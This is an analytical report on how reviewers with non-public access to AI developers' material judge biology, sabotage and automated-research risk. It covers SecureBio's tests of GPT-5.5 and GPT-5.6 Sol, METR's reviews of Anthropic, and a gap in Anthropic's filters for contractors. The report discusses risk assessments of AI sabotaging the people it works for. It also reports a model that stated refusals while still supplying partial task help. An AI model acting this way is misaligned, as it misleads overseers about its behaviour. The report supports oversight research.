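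In August 2026, Anthropic corrected its February risk rating. It attributed the correction to the gap in its filters for contractors, so the correction isn't evidence of an institute's influence. Anthropic also reports that CAISI agreed Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI did so after the export order, in a discussion of cybersecurity.

### Why missing evidence proves little

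The institutes could have had other effects that the public can't see. They can send findings to a developer before a release, as they did in 2024. If a tester then persuades the company to change a paragraph of its draft card or add another week of testing, the public sees only the finished card and the release date. Some findings may also be classified.

A test can be valuable even when nothing changes. If CAISI had found a dangerous new ability in GPT-5.5, OpenAI might have needed stronger safeguards, so it was useful to learn that CAISI saw no broad increase. This was true even though OpenAI was going to treat the model as High anyway. UK AISI also tests models partly to help governments understand the risks, and system cards may never show that benefit. A company might also test more carefully because it expects an institute to check its work.

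The companies' incentives also affect which results become public. OpenAI and Anthropic have good reasons to announce that government experts helped them fix a flaw, but less reason to announce that an expert thought they had put a model in the wrong category. The present record of several repairs and no changed decisions is what an outsider would expect if the institutes had influenced only safeguards, but it could also result if they had influenced decisions too and the companies had publicised only the repairs.

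Silence is still weak evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that an institute has changed at least one company's decision about biology, and a 30% chance that the public would have heard about it. After hearing nothing, the outsider should lower the 20% to:

(0.20 × 0.70) ÷ (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80) = 15%

These numbers are invented, but the estimate would fall much further only if companies usually disclosed such changes, and nothing in their policies suggests they do.

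After the export order, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models and safeguards, and staff to work with the testers, but it didn't promise to publish the testers' findings. A developer could make the institutes' influence much easier to judge by stating in each system card whether an institute disagreed with the developer's biology classification and whether the developer changed anything as a result. It could do this without describing any tests.

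## Do reviewers who see non-public material reach different conclusions?

Some private reviewers publish their reasoning, so their work is a better test of this question than the government institutes' mostly unpublished findings. In most published cases, reviewers who saw non-public material didn't dispute the company's overall estimate of the risk. They were more likely to object to the argument for it, or to think a model might have crossed a threshold. The sharpest disagreements come from METR's reviews of Anthropic, and none of those is about biology.

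The effect of access is easier to see when the same people make two judgments, one with limited access and one with more. Comparing different reviewers is a weak test. If METR disagrees with someone who read only the public report, the cause could be METR's extra evidence, its expertise or its standards. Two cases come close to comparing the same reviewers at different levels of access: SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol with and without the model's refusals, and METR's review of a chapter on automated research.

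### SecureBio's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

SecureBio is the most relevant outside reader of Anthropic's biology chapters. It has published a pilot review of the company's previous risk report and in October 2026 was reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). A group of reviewers who had only the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 cited SecureBio's review as a model for future releases. They wanted an outside assessor to see all the non-public data behind a risk decision, get answers to follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions.

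Reuters doesn't report what SecureBio concluded in the pilot, but it describes the terms of the August review. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. SecureBio is in the first, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions in public. METR is in the third tier, with similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

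The reviewer that specialises in biology therefore has the weakest rights. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the August review. Until then, readers can't infer much from the absence of an unfavourable review, because Anthropic could have declined to approve one.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio's work for OpenAI involved access to models, not to internal reports. In April 2026 SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5, and the newer one scored 52.0% on its 322-question virology test. OpenAI's own figure was 53.7%, on a slightly larger set of 350 SecureBio questions. The two scores are close, so on this result readers of the public card were not missing much.

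SecureBio reports a margin of ±0.3 points from at least ten runs. A margin that small can only cover variation between runs, because with 322 questions, the choice of questions alone adds about five points of uncertainty in each direction.

SecureBio's report is more useful on refusals, some of which still contained useful information. On one agentic task, the model stated a refusal in every run but still earned marks for supplying part of what the task required. A summary that gave only the refusal rate would have made the model look safer than it was. But because OpenAI had switched its filters off, SecureBio couldn't tell how much of this material a customer would have received.

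Three of SecureBio's scientists also questioned the two versions for about 22 hours in total. In one conversation, GPT-5.5 received a set of samples and a research aim, and the experiments it proposed largely matched those in a study that was still unpublished. It therefore couldn't have copied the plan from the literature, though an experienced researcher might have suggested similar experiments. The model also misread a published paper and kept defending its misreading until someone pointed out the error.

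SecureBio thought GPT-5.5's caution probably limited its help to novices. It was more worried about experts, and concluded that the model's potential to help them with sophisticated planning remained a serious concern. SecureBio doesn't claim that GPT-5.5 reaches Critical, OpenAI's threshold for help to experts. But a reader who knew only that OpenAI was treating the model as High, the threshold for help to people with basic training, could easily overlook SecureBio's concern about experts.

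Access clearly changed a biology result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group of organisations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio had a version that represented the launch model and a "railfree" version with neither filters nor trained refusals. In an agentic test concerning the checks that commercial DNA suppliers run on orders, the launch version refused outright, while the railfree version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded. Its approach was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. A tester with only the launch version would have learned that the refusal worked on this task, but nothing about the model's ability to do it.

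SecureBio's harshest finding didn't depend on pre-release access. After the limited release, it tested the safeguards with BioTIER, its collection of harmless and risky biology prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol responded correctly to 99% of the safe prompts but refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. OpenAI may define dangerous questions differently from SecureBio, but any approved customer with a similar set of prompts could have noticed the gap.

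Results from a pre-release version can also become outdated. In April, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on a test of rare specialist knowledge. Its later report puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 68%, about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5, which implies that GPT-5.5's score had risen to roughly 59%. OpenAI may have improved the model before release, or SecureBio may have changed its settings. Anyone relying on the April figure would underestimate GPT-5.5 by about six points.

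### What could outsiders conclude about Mythos 5.1?

The reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 had none of this access. They agreed with Anthropic that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but they were less comfortable with the evidence. Anthropic's decision depended heavily on the opinions of what may have been fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May. They were also concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a similar version of the model to study other risks.

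All of these criticisms came from reading the public evidence and noticing what was missing. The agreement about CB-2 is weaker support for Anthropic than it may appear, because the reviewers relied on evidence that Anthropic had selected. If the company had left out an alarming result, the reviewers would have been misled too.

The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had underestimated the model on an exercise in modelling and designing RNA sequences. Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They based this on a price of $50 per million tokens for a related model, Claude Fable 5.1, and on pay of $150 to $250 an hour for scientists in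 the field.

Those inputs give a higher range:

Lowest: (2 × $150) ÷ $50 = 6

Highest: (3 × $250) ÷ $50 = 15

Adding $10 to the model's cost for the processor would lower the range only to between 5 and 12.5. To get a ratio of 2 from the same wages and prices, a participant paid $150 an hour would have to stop after 40 minutes. The reviewers may have allowed for something they didn't list, but their estimate doesn't follow from the figures they published.

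A cost ratio also can't show that the model was short of resources. A million tokens costs less than a scientist's afternoon, but it is enough for several long books, far more than the scientist could write in that time. A more useful test, and one of the reviewers' requests, is to give the model a larger token budget and see whether its score rises. If Anthropic never ran that test, even someone who read its entire internal file wouldn't know whether more tokens would have helped.

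### METR's reviews of sabotage and automated research

METR's reviews of Anthropic give more detail about what non-public material adds, though they are not about biology. METR has been able to compare public and private text since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which it received both redacted and unredacted drafts.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people it works for. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) calls the evidence generally clear but finds that more analysis would have helped in some places. With this fuller access, METR mostly gave advice on how to improve the report.

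METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report didn't adequately support it.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Some of METR's objections didn't depend on that material. For instance, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research before it could fully automate the work, a gap that a careful public reader could have noticed. METR also doubted Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model because the sample was small,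 the questions were too coarse, and METR's own earlier research had shown that it is hard to get reliable answers from such surveys.

One objection probably did depend on private data. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative, which would be hard to discover without seeing the individual responses or asking about them.

Suppose a company makes such an error when it asks ten employees whether a model could do their job. It reports ten noes, but one person left the question blank. With ten real noes, up to about 26% of all staff could think the answer was yes without the survey result being very surprising. With nine, the figure is about 28%. The small sample is a much bigger problem than the error, which barely changes the statistics but still raises doubts about how carefully the company handled the rest of the data.

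METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field. The comparison is close to ideal because the same reviewer gave both judgments, but much of the evidence that reassured METR was not private.

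#### The disagreement in November

METR found more to dispute in the same part of the August risk report. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

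METR published a broader study of Anthropic on the same day. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data. She says METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. One of METR's main pieces of evidence was the test scores of every model Anthropic had built, including three internal models better than anything the public had seen.

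Those unpublished scores seem to have made a real difference, turning a reasonable suspicion into a better-supported estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at the public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting acceleration. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend. But he thinks outsiders could have expected METR's result, because Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its card for Claude Opus 5.5.

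The public can check only part of METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have reached a different estimate from the same files.

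Biology reviewers comparing the public cards could similarly miss a change in the trend if a company's best biology results come from an unreleased model, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

### The contractors without filters

A reviewer who reads the full version of a report is still limited by what its author knows. Anthropic's February risk report had a large gap that nobody could have found by reading the unredacted version.

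Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate their answers. Its biology filters, introduced in May 2025, didn't run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms until April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 per person.

A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so staff had to go back to the raw transcripts to find conversations that the filters would have flagged. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic acknowledges that many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the attackers covered by CB-1, who have only a basic technical background. It also thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

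After finding the problem, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming by others | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 unexplained transcripts and a random 30 from the red-teaming exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had both good and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

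That conclusion depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognised dangerous conversations. According to The Next Web, staff checked only the transcripts the model had flagged, so they wouldn't have noticed any dangerous ones it missed. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would have been a useful check, but it couldn't have ruled out rare misuse. If staff had read 300 and found nothing dangerous, they could have been fairly confident that fewer than 1% were dangerous, but 1% of a collection this large would still be a great many conversations.

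Anthropic later corrected its February rating from very low to low because of this gap. To catch it earlier, a reviewer would have had to look beyond the document, for example by asking for a list of every way people could reach the models and checking whether the filters were running on each. Access like an employee's might make this easier, but it wouldn't guarantee that a reviewer would catch the gap, since Anthropic's own employees took eleven months to fix it.

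Outsiders can sometimes find a fault without privileged access. In April 2026, someone outside the company told Anthropic about a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The flaw was open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biology filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

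Anthropic says that finding the filter gap makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other companies may not have had such a gap, or may not have looked for one.

### Who controls a review?

A reviewer's access is less useful to the public if the company can decide what the reviewer says. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association that includes SecureBio, has a standard for independent assessments called AEF-1. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and describes how it applies the standard.

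SecureBio asks for models without safety filters or refusal training, discloses which versions it received, and says publicly if its access was inadequate. It chooses its own methods. Some companies cover the cost of an assessment and others don't. SecureBio discloses the funding and never lets payment depend on the results, which removes the most obvious financial pressure. But it needs companies to invite it back, so it still has an incentive to be polite.

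A developer can read SecureBio's report before publication and ask SecureBio to redact confidential business information, but has no authority to hide poor performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio also withholds hazardous biological information, which it identifies by using its own list of prompts that models should refuse, or by consulting people in universities, civil society and government. It promises to say whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

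That promise is especially useful in biology. Suppose SecureBio published a low estimate of risk with two paragraphs missing. Readers could still follow the reasoning if the missing text only described a test question, but they would have to trust SecureBio if it contained the main reason for the low estimate. They could learn which was the case from a single sentence that revealed neither paragraph.

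SecureBio's principles are harder to reconcile with the first tier of Anthropic's scheme. A rule against hiding unfavourable findings limits what Anthropic can cut from a review, but if SecureBio needs approval to publish, Anthropic could still withhold the whole review. SecureBio could protect itself by announcing when it has finished a review and whether it is waiting for approval.

METR's experience shows that redaction depends on more than a company's formal rights. A company that gives a reviewer more access may also have more to redact. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed another part of the August report. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted anything, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept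 their conclusions. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from a much deeper METR study. The earlier reviewers had read only the internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal.

Jurkovic and colleagues took on their review before Anthropic announced better terms for METR on 15 October, and didn't get the wider access. Reuters reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the missing text. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess or depend on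 it financially.

Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their reviewers, and experts told Reuters that this is a concern. A company could avoid a harsh review by picking a friendly reviewer, without interfering in the review. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* adds that companies often set the scope of biology testing and don't have to act on what the testers find. It proposes that the US government require independent biology tests for any model it buys or deploys.

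### Public-only and fuller-access judgments

The table leaves out SecureBio's pilot because Reuters doesn't report its verdict. The first three rows are about biology and the others are not.

| Subject | What the reviewers had | Their judgment | Compared with the company's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 | Public evidence only | Probably below CB-2, but with too few experts and no disclosed outside assessment | Same conclusion, less satisfied with the evidence |
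| GPT-5.5 | Two pre-release versions without filters | Help for experts is a serious concern, and resistance to jailbreaks is uncertain | Compatible with OpenAI's treating it as High, but more concerned with experts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Pre-release versions with and without refusals, then the released model | Very capable, and refused only 66% of high-risk prompts | SecureBio's summary doesn't judge OpenAI's classification |
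| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials | Evidence generally clear, with more analysis needed in places | Mostly suggestions for improvement |
| Automated research, February report | Non-public materials and answers to questions | Risk very low, but the report doesn't adequately support this | Same conclusion, different view of the evidence |
| Automated research, August report | Private report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but models may have crossed the early warning threshold | Same view of the risk, disagreement about the threshold |
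| Speed of Anthropic's progress | Public model scores only | A single jump is a defensible reading, though Mowshowitz doubted it | Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times |
| Speed of Anthropic's progress | Scores of internal models and other private data | About twice as fast as a year earlier | Higher than Anthropic's earlier minimum |
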